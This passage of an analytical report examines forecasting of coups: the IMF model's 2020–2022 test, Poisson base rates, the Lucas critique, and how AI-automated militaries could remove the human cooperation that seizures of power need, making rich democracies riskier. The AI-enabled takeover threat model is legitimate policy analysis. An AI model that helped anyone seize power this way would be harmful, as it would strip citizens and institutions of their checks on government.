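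This doesn't prove that weaker penalties caused the wave, since insurgencies were spreading through the Sahel in the same years. But anyone who extrapolated the downward trend in 2018 was relying on a policy that foreign governments could reverse.

### How the IMF model did

*Political Fragility* (Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues, 2024), an International Monetary Fund working paper, reports the most direct test of a coup model against the wave. The researchers collected data on 192 countries, fitted random forests to the years 1970–2019, and tested them on the held-out years 2020–2022. The outcome was Powell and Thyne's list of successful and failed coups. The 55 predictors, lagged by a year, covered demography, development, governance, economic policy and stability, and conflict.

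The model discriminated well in the test, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.878. Ten countries had coups in the period, and the model ranked all of them except Myanmar among the 25 at highest risk. Choosing 25 of the 192 countries at random would have included one or two of the ten.

A fairer comparison is with someone who knew only that coups tend to happen in sub-Saharan Africa, where all nine of the model's hits were. Picking 25 of the region's roughly 48 countries at random would have caught between four and five of those nine on average, so the model did about twice as well. It missed the one coup country outside the region.

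The result should be discounted somewhat because the top 25 is based on each country's average predicted risk over the three test years, and the predictions for 2021 and 2022 could use information from 2020 and 2021. Mali's coup in August 2020 would have raised its predicted risk for 2021, and therefore its average, because recent coup history is one of the strongest predictors. The yearly predictions are legitimate, but a forecaster at the end of 2019 could not have drawn up quite the same list.

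Cebotari and colleagues also built their model after the wave had started, and say that the surge of 2020 to 2022 prompted it. They left those years out of the fitting, but knowing about them could have influenced which predictors they collected and which version of the model they preferred, even without deliberate tuning. Anyone choosing predictors in 2022 would know that insurgency in the Sahel was worth including. Beger and Ward published their forecasts for 2020 without knowing about the wave, but a single year contains too few coups to test a model properly.

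Outsiders cannot easily run a cleaner test with the coups that have happened since. Sixteen of the 25 countries on the list had no coup in the period, and Cebotari and colleagues withheld the results for those 16 as politically sensitive, so readers cannot check whether Madagascar or Benin was among them.

The predictors' contributions to coup risk changed considerably over the five decades. From the 1970s to the 1990s, the main contributors were unstable economies, weak policies, poverty, young populations and poor governance. During most of the last two decades, better economic management and governance lowered predicted risk below its long-run average, and political instability made up a larger share of the remaining risk. The change was especially sharp in the Middle East and Central Asia, where economic instability contributed most until the early 1990s, but social and political instability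 made up almost all of the contribution in the years before the Arab Spring.

Changes in the predictors' contributions don't by themselves show that the causes of coups changed. Cebotari and colleagues measured each contribution with Shapley values, which assign each predictor a share of the difference between a prediction and the average prediction. If inflation falls worldwide, its contribution will shrink even if high inflation is as dangerous as before. A single model fitted to all fifty years can therefore show shifting contributions without a structural break. Refitting the model to recent years is more informative. When they did this for 2000 to 2019, political instability moved up the ranking of predictors, which suggests that part of the shift came from a change in how the predictors relate to coups.

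The model succeeds mostly at ranking coup risk. Cebotari and colleagues note that it picks up lasting differences between countries more than short-term stresses. They also plot its average predicted probability alongside the number of coups each year, and both rise after 2020. But the two lines have separate scales, so the chart shows that they moved in the same direction, not whether the probabilities were too high or too low.

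### How surprising was the wave?

Suppose successful coups happen independently of one another at an average rate of one a year. The number in a year then follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of five or more is

$$P(N \geq 5) = 1 - e^{-1}\left(1 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{6} + \tfrac{1}{24}\right) \approx 0.0037$$

or about 0.4%. There were five in 2021: Myanmar, Chad, Mali, Guinea and Sudan. On this calculation, 2021 was a one-in-270-year event, and it would be natural to conclude that the underlying rate had changed.

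An average of one successful coup a year is at the top of the range for the 2010s. That decade had seven fairly clear successes: Niger in 2010, Mali and Guinea-Bissau in 2012, Egypt in 2013, Thailand in 2014, Zimbabwe in 2017 and Sudan in 2019. In three more cases, Egypt in 2011, Burkina Faso in 2014 and Algeria in 2019, a president fell during mass protests, and coders could reasonably disagree about whether the army's part made it a coup. Counting only the seven clear cases gives 0.7 a year, which lowers the probability of five or more in one year to 0.08%.

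A longer baseline gives a very different result. Cincotta's later curve, based on data from 1995 to 2019, implies 6 to 11 successful coups from 2020 to 2024, or 1.2 to 2.2 a year. At those rates, the probability of five or more in a given year is between 0.8% and 7%. Cincotta had counted seven by the end of 2022, and Niger and Gabon brought the total to nine in 2023, which is within the range. Like the IMF model, this forecast came out when the wave was well under way, but its rates came from the earlier data.

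The wave looks even milder when failed attempts are counted too. Cebotari and colleagues report an average of three attempts a year in 2010–2019, the lowest of any decade in their data, and 15 attempts from 2020 to early September 2023. At three a year, we would expect about 11 in that time, and the chance of 15 or more is around 15%. (If the true average was 2.5, which also rounds to three, the chance is about 5%.) Their training data contain 293 attempts in fifty years, or almost six a year, so even during the wave attempts were less common than in the training period.

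The Poisson calculation also assumes that coups are independent, and they are clearly not spread evenly over time. In Powell and Thyne's data, Cebotari and colleagues found that 46% of coups came within two years of another in an adjacent country, and 65% within five years. Some of this clustering would happen without influence across borders, because coup-prone countries tend to be next to each other. Researchers disagree about whether plotters also copy their neighbours. Ben Hammou and Powell think they do, but slowly. Egypt's Free Officers took power in 1952, and the first successful imitation in the region came in Iraq six years later, too long a delay for most statistical tests to detect.

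The arithmetic is nearly the same whether coups cluster because of imitation or because neighbours share the same troubles. Suppose coups still average one a year, but the underlying rate varies, so that some years are quiet and others turbulent. If the rate follows an exponential distribution, the variance of the yearly count is two instead of one, and the probability of at least $n$ coups is $(1/2)^n$. The probability of at least five coups is then about 3%, more than eight times the Poisson figure.

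People singled out 2021 after seeing how many coups it had, so the relevant question is how often a long period would include at least one year this extreme. Over twenty years, the chance of at least one year with five or more successful coups is about 7% under the Poisson model and 47% under the version with a varying rate. If the rate does vary this much, a year like 2021 doesn't call for a new theory. The variance of two is an assumption, but a plausible one for events that depend on regional wars and economic crises.

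The wave lasted longer than one year, which is better evidence of a change than 2021 alone. There were twelve successful coups from 2020 to 2025, counting Myanmar and the eleven African cases. At a rate of one a year, the chance of twelve or more in six years is about 2%. At 1.7 a year, the middle of Cincotta's range, the expected number is about ten, so twelve would be unremarkable. The rate probably rose compared with the 2010s, but those years were unusually quiet. A forecaster who averaged over a longer period would have been much less surprised.

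### Why stable rankings are only mildly reassuring

In both trials, the ranking of countries held up better than the overall level of risk. A country's young age, poverty and past coups still predicted its vulnerability after 1991, and the IMF model identified nearly all the vulnerable countries after 2019. But the risk for a country of a given age at least halved within a few years, and whether the later wave of coups was surprising depends on which decades are used for the average. Anyone taking a base rate from coup data should therefore allow for an error of at least a factor of two in either direction, even before considering AI.

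The stable rankings would be more reassuring if the shocks had been more varied. Soldiers in poor countries carried out most coups before 1991, most in the following decades and nearly all since 2020. The shocks changed how much soldiers stood to gain from a coup or how angry they were. Soldiers still needed the rest of the army to join in or stand aside, and the countries where that was easiest in 1985 were mostly the same ones in 2021. A ranking built on characteristics that change slowly, over decades, will survive any shock that leaves those characteristics relevant.

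AI could instead raise the risk in the countries ranked least likely to have coups, because rich democracies are among the most likely to have highly capable AI systems and automated armed forces first. The models would then be wrong about how countries rank as well as about the overall level of risk, and neither the 1990s nor the 2020s tests that possibility.

The models also contain very little information about differences in coup risk among rich countries. In the IMF model, predicted risk stops falling once income per person passes roughly \$2,500, adjusted for local prices, or once older people make up 5–6% of the population. Every rich democracy passed both thresholds long ago, so income and age cannot be used to predict whether France is safer than Canada.

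Cincotta's curve gives countries with median ages of about 36 to 45 a 0.9% chance of a successful coup in five years, with a range of 0.4% to 1.4%. Thailand and Switzerland are both in this group. The narrow range reflects uncertainty about where the curve lies and doesn't account for how much those two countries differ. An analyst who used 0.9% as the starting point for Switzerland would be relying largely on coups in younger and poorer states, plus a few in places like Thailand.

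Coups in older countries may be slightly more relevant to AI than other coups. Cincotta found that they were about twice as likely as coups in young countries to be palace coups, in which a faction of the ruling government takes over. An official who controls a government's AI systems would be more like a palace plotter than a frontline soldier in Niger, though there are few such coups to study.

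## Judging whether AI breaks the link between past predictors and future coups

A coup requires enough soldiers and officials to join in or stay out of the way, and neither the end of the Cold War nor the wave of coups since 2020 changed that. If AI changed that requirement, forecasters would have to decide how far to trust a statistical relationship when the people whose behavior produced it may start to act differently, a problem economists have argued about for fifty years.

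### Lucas's argument

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that the models governments were using to compare economic policies could not do that job, however well they forecast. Such a model has the form

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t)$$

where $y_t$ is the state of the economy, $x_t$ includes policies such as tax rates, $\varepsilon_t$ is chance, and $\theta$ stands for the numbers that economists estimate from past data. To try out a new policy, they changed $x$ and kept $\theta$ as it was. Lucas objected that $\theta$ summarises the decisions of households and firms, who made those decisions with some expectation of what the government would do next. A new policy changes the expectation, so it changes $\theta$ as well.

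One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. The economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of such credits by assuming that firms expect them to be permanent. But a government that wants firms to invest during a slump needs them to see the credit as temporary, so that they buy before it expires.

A one-year tax credit lowers the cost of using a machine much more than a permanent one does. With Lucas's figures of 14% a year for the cost of capital and 15% for wear, a firm that buys a \$100 machine and sells it after a year loses \$14 in interest and \$15 in wear, so the year's use costs \$29. A permanent 10% credit lowers every price by a tenth, including the resale price, so the firm saves \$2.90 and the year's use costs \$26.10. If the credit lasts only one year, the firm pays \$90 but can resell the machine for the full \$85, so it saves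 \$11.40 and the year's use costs \$17.60.

Firms would also learn to wait for the credit. Suppose that a year without the credit has a one-in-five chance of being followed by a year with it. A firm that buys without the credit then risks a fall in the machine's resale value, which raises the cost of a year's use to about \$30.70. Switching the credit on therefore saves \$13.10, and the effect on investment is about 4.5 times what the standard method predicts. If the credit were available every other year, the ratio would be about seven. Lucas thought that more realistic delays in investment would lower the 4.5 somewhat, but an estimate that fitted past data perfectly could still be several times too small.

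Lucas thought econometric models forecast well a few quarters ahead, partly because forecasters kept correcting them for recent errors. Coup forecasters can do the same in the Sahel, where there are enough coups to learn from. In consolidated democracies, each year without a coup appears to confirm the model, so forecasters have no errors to correct until the first seizure of power.

Lucas also noted that some drift in $\theta$ comes from new technology rather than from people adapting to a policy. Strictly speaking, his critique covers only the drift caused by adaptation. AI could cause both kinds. It could change what a seizure of power requires, and people would then respond. A general who would never have risked approaching fellow officers might consider acting alone, and a worried parliament might insist on human crews for armed drones.

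### The argument applied to coups

Someone who expects coup models to break down because of AI is probably relying on an argument like this:

1. Past coups needed the cooperation of many people.
2. Advanced AI can replace those people.
3. Income, youth, coup history and the other known predictors work through those people's willingness to cooperate.
4. Therefore the predictors will fail once AI can replace them.

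Past coups did need many people's cooperation, but most of those people only had to stay out of the way. A machine that replaced the ten soldiers in Ghana's 1981 coup would have saved the plotters little trouble, because they would still have needed thousands of others to do nothing.

AI therefore matters most if it can defeat the units that might defend the government, or if it has already taken over their work, so that nobody is left to intervene. A forecaster should watch how much of the whole force has been automated, including the units around the capital, and pay less attention to whether plotters have advanced tools. Automation also matters in the weeks after a takeover, when the new rulers need people to collect taxes and keep the power stations running. A general strike can still defeat them unless machines can do that work.

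### How far automation had gone by late 2026

Ukraine has gone furthest in replacing soldiers with machines, largely because it is short of soldiers. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone 2026) reports that frontline units often had 50–60% of their authorised strength, and that in some sectors at most 12 fighters held 5 to 10 kilometres of front. About 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and around two million men were evading mobilisation. Drones, ground robots, sensors and mines were doing much of what infantry used to do.

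*Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026) gives Defence Ministry figures showing that supply and evacuation missions by ground robots rose from 7,511 in January to 25,143 in August, doubling about every four months. Ukraine has also begun using ground robots in attacks. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, describes an assault that Russian drones stopped, but expects later ones to do better because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands.

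This is good evidence that machines can take over dangerous work when people are unavailable or unwilling. It is weaker evidence that they can replace the people whose cooperation a coup needs, because human crews still control most of the machines, and a crew can refuse to fire on parliament. Carrying ammunition along a front is also easier than holding a capital full of civilians. Even so, a plotter has fewer people to persuade when a force needs one operator where it used to need a squad.

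The United States is well behind. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) finds that U.S. military AI consists mostly of narrow tools that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. These tools greatly increased the speed and scale of American airstrikes in Iran, but drones still needed a lot of pilot involvement. *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) describes soldiers at Fort Bragg in August 2026 testing how unmanned systems could help, rather than replace, troops breaching obstacles.

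Civilian government is harder to judge, because an official who uses AI to draft letters can still refuse to sign them. The relevant measure is how many decisions would still go through if officials walked out. Fairly simple software can already remove some human checks. Between 2016 and 2019, an Australian welfare scheme known as Robodebt automatically raised hundreds of thousands of debts, many without a lawful basis. But people had designed the scheme and kept it running, and they could have stopped it.

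By late 2026, then, no government had a force or a civil service that could seize and run a country without willing people. The claim that AI can replace those people is a forecast about later systems, and the Ukrainian figures make it more plausible than it was in 2024.

### Motive and opportunity

The known predictors might be linked to coups through motive, meaning how much someone wants to take power, or through opportunity, meaning whether enough others would go along. If AI replaces cooperators, the links through motive may survive and the links through opportunity may not. Most predictors plausibly involve both. The entries in this table are reasoned guesses, since nobody has measured the two links separately:

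| Predictor | Possible link through motive | Possible link through opportunity | Likely fate if AI replaces cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | Controlling the state is one of the few ways to get rich | Poorly paid soldiers are easier to recruit | Weakens |
| Young population | Young officers have few other prospects | There are many discontented recruits | Weakens |
| Past coups | Old rivalries persist | Soldiers expect others to accept another coup | Weakens a lot |
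| Insurgency | Heavy losses anger frontline officers | Whole units share the grievance | Partly survives |
| Weak foreign penalties | Plotters expect to keep what they seize | Officials expect aid to continue, so they stay at work | Mostly survives |

Comparing successful coup attempts with failed ones does not reliably show whether a predictor reflects motive or opportunity, because plotters choose when to try. An officer who expects no support does not try and so never appears in the data, which leaves mostly attempts where somebody expected enough cooperation. Without this selection, a predictor of success among attempts should be a predictor of opportunity, since everyone who attempts a coup evidently wants to and success depends on who cooperates.

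The distinction matters enormously for rich democracies. Let $m$ be the chance that, in a given year, someone in a position to seize power would do so if enough people went along, and let $o$ be the chance that enough people would. The probability of a successful seizure is then roughly

$$p = m \times o$$

and past data reveal only the product. Suppose $p$ is one in 10,000. Perhaps $m$ is one in 100 and $o$ is also one in 100, so that would-be autocrats are fairly common but almost never find accomplices. Or perhaps $m$ is one in 5,000 and $o$ is one half, so that hardly anyone wants to try. If AI raises $o$ to one half, the risk in the first country goes up fifty times, to 0.5% a year. In the second it does not change at all. The two countries had identical records.

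South Korea is some evidence that the need for cooperation can constrain a seizure of power in a rich democracy. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, but many soldiers moved slowly or avoided using force, and legislators voted the decree down within hours. One case is not enough to estimate $m$, but this one counts against the view that rich democracies are safe only because nobody in them wants to seize power.

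Motive may also change. Davidson and colleagues suggest that leaders might consider seizing power only once they see a clear opportunity. If so, $m$ would rise along with $o$, and predictors of motive would become less reliable too. This part of the problem most resembles Lucas's tax credit, where the firms' plans depended on what they expected to be possible next year.

### What past data cannot estimate

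A simple coup model shows exactly what is missing from the data. Let $x$ be a predictor such as income, and let $A$ be 1 if AI can replace cooperators in that country and year, and 0 if it cannot. Then

$$\text{logit}(p) = a + bx + cA + dAx$$

where $\text{logit}(p)$ is the logarithm of the odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The number $a$ sets the general level of risk and $b$ is the effect of income in a world without such AI. If AI arrives, $c$ shifts the odds of a coup by the same factor in every country, and $d$ changes the effect of income.

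In every past row $A$ is 0, so the last two terms vanish. An analyst fits the model by choosing the values that maximise the log-likelihood, which is a measure of how well the probabilities match the recorded outcomes $y_i$:

$$\log L = \sum_i \left[\, y_i(a+bx_i) - \log\left(1+e^{a+bx_i}\right) \right]$$

Neither $c$ nor $d$ appears in it, so any values of the two fit the past equally well. Adding another thousand country-years would make the estimates of $a$ and $b$ more precise but would not narrow down $c$ or $d$. A random forest does no better, because a decision tree cannot split on a column that never varies.

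Some invented numbers show how much this leaves open. Let $x$ be 0 for a poor country with an annual risk of 3% and 1 for a rich one with a risk of 0.01%. These are some of the possibilities once $A$ is 1:

| $c$ | $d$ | Risk in the poor country | Risk in the rich country | What AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.0% | 0.01% | Nothing |
| −0.69 | 0 | 1.5% | 0.005% | Halves the odds everywhere |
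| 1.10 | 0 | 8.5% | 0.03% | Triples the odds everywhere |
| 0 | 4.61 | 3.0% | 1.0% | Removes most of the protection of wealth |
| 0 | 6.40 | 3.0% | 5.7% | Makes the rich country the riskier one |

A forecaster who says that "the old model will stop working" could mean several things, each of which needs a different fix. AI might change the mix of cases, for example by putting millions out of work and making a country poorer. In that case $x$ would change, and the old model would handle this correctly with new inputs. AI might change the overall rate, through $c$. The old ranking of countries would then still be useful, but the probabilities would need rescaling, as happened after the Cold War. If AI changes the relation between the predictors and coups, through $d$, even the ranking can be wrong, as in the last row of the table.

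The first real data will probably not be enough to tell whether AI breaks the link between past predictors and coups. If the first countries to automate their armies are all rich, then $x$ is 1 wherever $A$ is 1, and only the sum $c+d$ can be estimated. That would be enough to forecast risk in other rich countries, but it would give no information about how AI affects poor ones. $A$ will also rise gradually, and data from countries where AI has replaced a tenth of the necessary people may not predict risk well in countries where it has replaced nearly all of them.

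The formula may be wrong to treat all seizures of power as one kind of event. Junior officers in Niger could keep attempting coups for the same reasons as before while a new, AI-enabled kind of takeover becomes possible in Washington. The old predictors would then still work for the coups they were built on, but the model's total would be too low because it left out the new kind. So the conclusion that the predictors "will fail" is too strong. A safer conclusion is that past data cannot show whether they will fail, and that the doubt is greatest for rich countries with automated forces.

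### How the critique has fared in economics

Economists have tested Lucas's argument for decades, and many of the early results were unfavourable to it. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's 1976 paper and checked its evidence. They found virtually no articles that supported the critique empirically, and numerous studies that refuted it for particular relations. In their own example, the demand for money in the United Kingdom, they tested for super exogeneity, which means that an equation's coefficients stay the same when the process that generates its inputs changes.

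Keynesian economists had said something similar from the start. *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*, by Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, describes how these economists treated the critique's importance as an empirical question and decided that it had little relevance to practical modelling. A coup forecaster could reasonably do the same, accepting that people may adapt in theory but keeping the old relation between predictors and coups until it visibly breaks down.

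Later work makes this record less reassuring, because it showed that the tests were weak. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, applied the super exogeneity test to a simulated economy in which the critique was quantitatively important, and the test could not detect it in small samples. Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, simulated the Federal Reserve's move to a much tougher policy on inflation around 1980. This change also made the economy less volatile, but the standard tests assumed that random errors were equally large before and after. Once Lubik and Surico corrected for this, they found that the coefficients had shifted in both the simulations and actual US data.

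Glenn Rudebusch gives a different explanation in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (2005). Past changes in monetary policy were fairly small, and plausible models of the economy are not very sensitive to changes of that size, so the old relations would look stable even if Lucas was right in principle.

Both explanations matter for coups. There are far fewer data on coups than on the macroeconomy, so a test is even less likely to detect a changed relation. Goemans and Marinov found no detectable change after 1991 in the effects of poverty and past coups, perhaps partly because there were few coups to study. Replacing the people whose consent a coup needs would also be a far bigger change than a central bank raising interest rates more sharply. So although the economic record is a good reason not to assume that every new technology invalidates old data, it gives little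 reason to expect the old relations to survive AI.

### Earlier technologies, defenders and slow adoption

Since 1950 armies have acquired helicopters, satellites, mobile phones and the internet, yet coups have kept much the same form. The soldiers who tried to seize power in Benin in December 2025 announced it on television, as plotters have done for decades. This suggests that a powerful technology does not necessarily transform coups. But broadcasting and telephones helped plotters reach the people whose cooperation they needed. They did not replace those people. The record over a longer period is less reassuring. In a chapter on AI and democracy, the political scientist Boix notes that new kinds of weapon have repeatedly altered how much power the state has.

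Defenders will also have AI, which could make $c$ negative by helping a government spot a plot early or keep control of its weapons when officers rebel. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a study of automation and democracy, suggests that AI could give autocrats a military advantage that makes coups against them less likely. But the defender here is whoever already controls the state, and the systems that protect a president from colonels would also help the president ignore a court. AI could therefore reduce military coups and increase self-coups, and a forecaster who used one value of $c$ for both would get both wrong.

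Legislatures and courts can gain protection too, but mostly through rules about who controls which AI systems. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. Whether to do this is a political decision, which the leader in office can influence.

Adoption may also be slow. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, identifies eight kinds of bottleneck for autonomous drones in the US military, including entrenched habits, slow procurement and dependence on Chinese components. Steckler expects these barriers to stay significant in peacetime or a limited war. A total war with a power like China would lower most of them, although some of the technical and industrial problems would still take time to solve. So when $A$ reaches 1 in the United States depends heavily on whether there is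 a major war, and a forecast for the next ten years should estimate the probability of such a war separately.

Slow adoption affects when the link between past predictors and coups might break, but not how badly. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance that AI can replace cooperators by 2036 still has to say what would happen if it can. The argument from slow adoption is also weaker against the scenario in which a company secretly builds its own force, since the company would not have to wait for Pentagon procurement.

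### Whether the conditions for democracy will last

All these replies assume that democracy in rich countries is secure unless something disturbs it. Garfinkel (2021) questions this in *Is democracy a fad?*. States have existed for about five thousand years, and nearly all of them have been dictatorships. Democracy has been common for roughly two hundred years. Other trends have lasted about that long and then reversed, including democracy in ancient Greece and witch-hunting in early modern Europe.

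The length of the trend is weak evidence by itself. Industrialisation is also about two hundred years old, and hardly anyone expects it to reverse. Garfinkel's better argument, which draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, is about why the two trends coincided. Landowners had a lot to fear from voters, who could divide up their estates. Factory owners had less to fear, because a factory is hard to divide and they benefited from an educated workforce. They also had more to lose by refusing reform, since workers in cities could organise and governments needed mass armies.

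Automation could undo much of this. If human labour lost its value, people could no longer exert pressure by striking or refusing to serve as soldiers, and machines could suppress protests. Most people might also depend on welfare payments, which would give them a strong reason to vote for heavy taxes on the machines' owners. Elites would then have more reason to end democracy and would risk less by doing so. Garfinkel would bet against democracy in the long run, but warns that theories of democratisation are very hard to confirm.

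von Knebel reaches a similar conclusion from a review of research in political science and economics. One strand of that research links the right to vote to war: most of Europe's universal suffrage laws came around major wars, when governments wanted citizens to fight and to pay taxes. Automated forces would weaken that bargain. von Knebel considers the automation of labour and rising inequality the greatest threats, however, and gives military automation a contributing role.

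Von Knebel's review concentrated on causes of democracy that automation was likely to affect and largely left out others, such as having democratic neighbours or a history of political pluralism, so the finding that automation threatens most of the causes examined is not very surprising. Von Knebel also acknowledges that modern democracy is too recent to provide much data. In addition, institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them, and courts and parties do not disappear as soon as a government stops needing conscripts.

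Oil states may be the closest thing to a past test. Their governments can become rich without a large, skilled workforce, and von Knebel cites research that oil-based economies are more likely to slide back into authoritarian rule. That supports the idea that wealth protects democracy partly because it usually depends on many people's work. If AI made other rich countries resemble oil states in this respect, $d$ would be positive. But the evidence is about shifts from democracy to autocracy in general, most of which are not sudden seizures by a small group.

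Garfinkel writes about centuries, so the essay should have little effect on a forecast that ends in 2036. Von Knebel considers large-scale automation particularly likely within five to ten years, and if that is right, it would matter a great deal for such a forecast. Either way, the near-zero coup record of the consolidated democracies comes entirely from decades in which governments needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so it is good evidence of how safe those countries are while that need lasts.

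## Estimating a rate from zero or very few cases

Long-established rich democracies have had almost no successful coups, and there has never been an AI-enabled seizure of power. Dividing events by country-years therefore gives a rate of zero or close to it. A rate of zero is useless as a forecast because it implies that the event is impossible. The standard methods for estimating rates from so few cases work tolerably for ordinary coups in these countries but help much less with AI-enabled seizures.

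### What a run of zeros implies

Suppose 30 democracies each go 50 years without a successful coup, for a total of 1,500 country-years. These figures are hypothetical but not wildly unrealistic. Assume every country has the same yearly probability $p$ of a successful coup. If country-years are independent, the chance of no successful coup in $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$.

The simplest thing to work out is how large $p$ could be before this record became surprising. If "surprising" means a chance below 5%, the limit is the value of $p$ at which $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

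$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, 1,500 country-years without a coup give a 95% upper bound of 0.2% a year, meaning that any higher rate would have produced at least one coup more than 95% of the time. The true rate could be a thousand times lower.

A best guess requires a prior, which is a distribution describing what the forecaster believed about $p$ before seeing the data. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace started with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After $n$ quiet country-years, the weight on each value is proportional to $(1-p)^n$, and the average is

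$$\frac{\int_0^1 p(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp} = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

This is Laplace's rule of succession for zero events, and it gives 1/1,502, or 0.067% a year. The statistician Harold Jeffreys used a prior proportional to $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which puts more weight near 0 and 1 and so suits events that are usually almost certain or almost impossible. With this prior, the estimate is $\frac{1}{2(n+1)}$, or 0.033% a year.

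| Method | Rate per year | Chance of a coup in one country over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three (upper bound) | 0.2% | 5.8% |
| Laplace | 0.067% | 2.0% |
| Jeffreys | 0.033% | 1.0% |

The last column is $1-(1-p)^{30}$. Every row uses the same data, so Laplace's estimate is twice Jeffreys' only because the priors differ. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021) explains the difference using virtual observations. Laplace's prior is equivalent to having already seen one success (here, a coup) and one failure, and Jeffreys' to half of each. Since no real coups have occurred, the numerator is just the number of virtual coups, which is half as large under Jeffreys' prior.

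Both priors also start from a 50% chance of a coup in the first year, which is implausible for a country like Denmark. A forecaster who started at one in 10,000, and gave that prior the weight of one virtual coup, would estimate one in 11,500 after 1,500 country-years without a coup. Laplace's estimate would be nearly eight times higher, so reasonable people can still disagree after that much data.

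These risks look small for one country but add up across the group. Over another 30 years, Laplace's prior implies a 37% chance of at least one successful coup among the 30 countries, and Jeffreys' prior implies about 21%. Both figures account for the estimated rate falling with each year without a successful coup.

### When country-years are linked

The calculation treats Denmark in 1994 and Denmark in 1995 as separate tests, although the constitution was the same and so were most of the officers. Countries are linked too, through alliances and shared economic conditions. If the outcomes in different years within a country have a correlation of $\rho$, then 50 years from that country are worth roughly

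$$\frac{50}{1+49\rho}$$

independent years. A correlation of just 0.05 reduces the 1,500 country-years to about 435.

| Independent country-years | 95% upper bound | Laplace | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.20% | 0.067% | 0.033% |
| 435 | 0.69% | 0.23% | 0.11% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 0.66% | 0.33% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 3.1% | 1.6% |

The bottom row treats each country's whole history as one observation, which is surely too pessimistic. But nobody knows which row is right, and moving down one or two rows changes the estimate more than switching from Laplace to Jeffreys.

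*Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US*, an essay on the site Skeptonomics, faces the same problem with real data. It counts 1,076 country-years in which a democracy was more than 50 years old, and none of those democracies became a dictatorship. If the years are independent, the upper bound on the risk is 0.34% a year. (The rule of three would give 0.28%; the essay's two-sided interval is slightly wider.) If each of the 25 countries counts as one observation instead, Laplace's rule gives 3.7%. The essay settles on a range of 0.2% to 1% but says it has no good way to choose within it.

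### Wealth and the claim that the risk is near zero

*Modernization*, by Przeworski and Limongi, provides the best-known evidence that rich democracies are safe. It covers 135 countries between 1950 and 1990. A democracy with an income below \$1,000 per person could expect to last about eight years. No democracy fell in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975, when its income was \$6,055 per person in 1985 prices, although 32 democracies spent a combined 736 years above that level. Of the 69 poorer democracies, 39 fell.

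The relation between income and democratic survival is strong, but the absence of failures above the income threshold is weaker evidence than it looks. By the rule of three, 736 country-years without a failure are compatible with a risk as high as 0.4% a year, or about 12% over 30 years. The threshold is also the income of the richest democracy that failed, so there could not have been any failures above it. Finding no failures above a threshold chosen in 1950, before the outcomes were known, would be much stronger evidence.

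In 2020 Przeworski put the chance that either side would refuse to respect the result of a US election at one in 1.8 million. *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US* argues that data from about a hundred democracies cannot support such a small number. The essay guesses that the number came from a regression, which would have to extend a curve fitted mostly to younger democracies to reach the United States, with its record 22 changes of power at elections. An estimate that far along the curve would depend almost entirely on the formula chosen for it. The essay's own range is roughly 10,000 times higher.

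Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, offers more careful estimates, using survival models. These estimate the chance that a democracy fails in a given year if it has lasted until then, based on its income, growth, age, past breakdowns and other characteristics. Treisman ran them with several datasets that define democracy differently, and obtained these risks for a country like the United States in the latest year with data:

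| Definition of breakdown | Estimated risk per year |
|---|---|
| Falls below the Polity project's threshold for democracy | 0.04% |
| No longer a democracy according to V-Dem | 0.07% |
| No longer "free" according to Freedom House | 0.6% |
| No longer an electoral democracy in the Lexical Index | 0.00002% |

The Polity and V-Dem figures are close to the Laplace and Jeffreys estimates for 1,500 country-years without an event, which is mildly reassuring. But the highest and lowest figures in the table differ by a factor of 30,000, and Treisman warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously. The Polity and V-Dem figures also cover more than coups. In the Polity data, elected leaders dismantling democracy from within caused 49% of breakdowns and coups caused 44%, so the risk of a coup alone should be lower.

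The comparisons between countries are probably more reliable than the absolute risk estimates. On the Polity measure, Germany in 1932 was 115 times more likely to lose its democracy than the United States was in 2018, and Chile in 1972 was 234 times more likely. The lowest estimated risk for any democracy that failed was 0.21%, for Greece in 1949, nearly five times the American figure.

There is also some evidence that the models get the total number of breakdowns right. Treisman fitted a version to data up to 1999, using only income and state capacity. For 2000 to 2018, it predicted 22 breakdowns on the Polity measure, which was the actual number, but only 19 on V-Dem's measure, when there were 40. Most breakdowns happen in young, fairly poor democracies, so even a perfect total would do little to show whether the American risk is 0.04% or 0.4%.

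Treisman also finds that, foreign occupations aside, no democracy has failed with an income above about \$26,000 per person or after lasting more than 52 years. Argentina's \$6,055 is about \$13,000 in the 2011 prices Treisman uses, so the income record has roughly doubled, partly because Treisman counts gradual erosion, as in Hungary in 2018. Still, a forecaster who treated the 1997 threshold as a law would have been wrong about Hungary.

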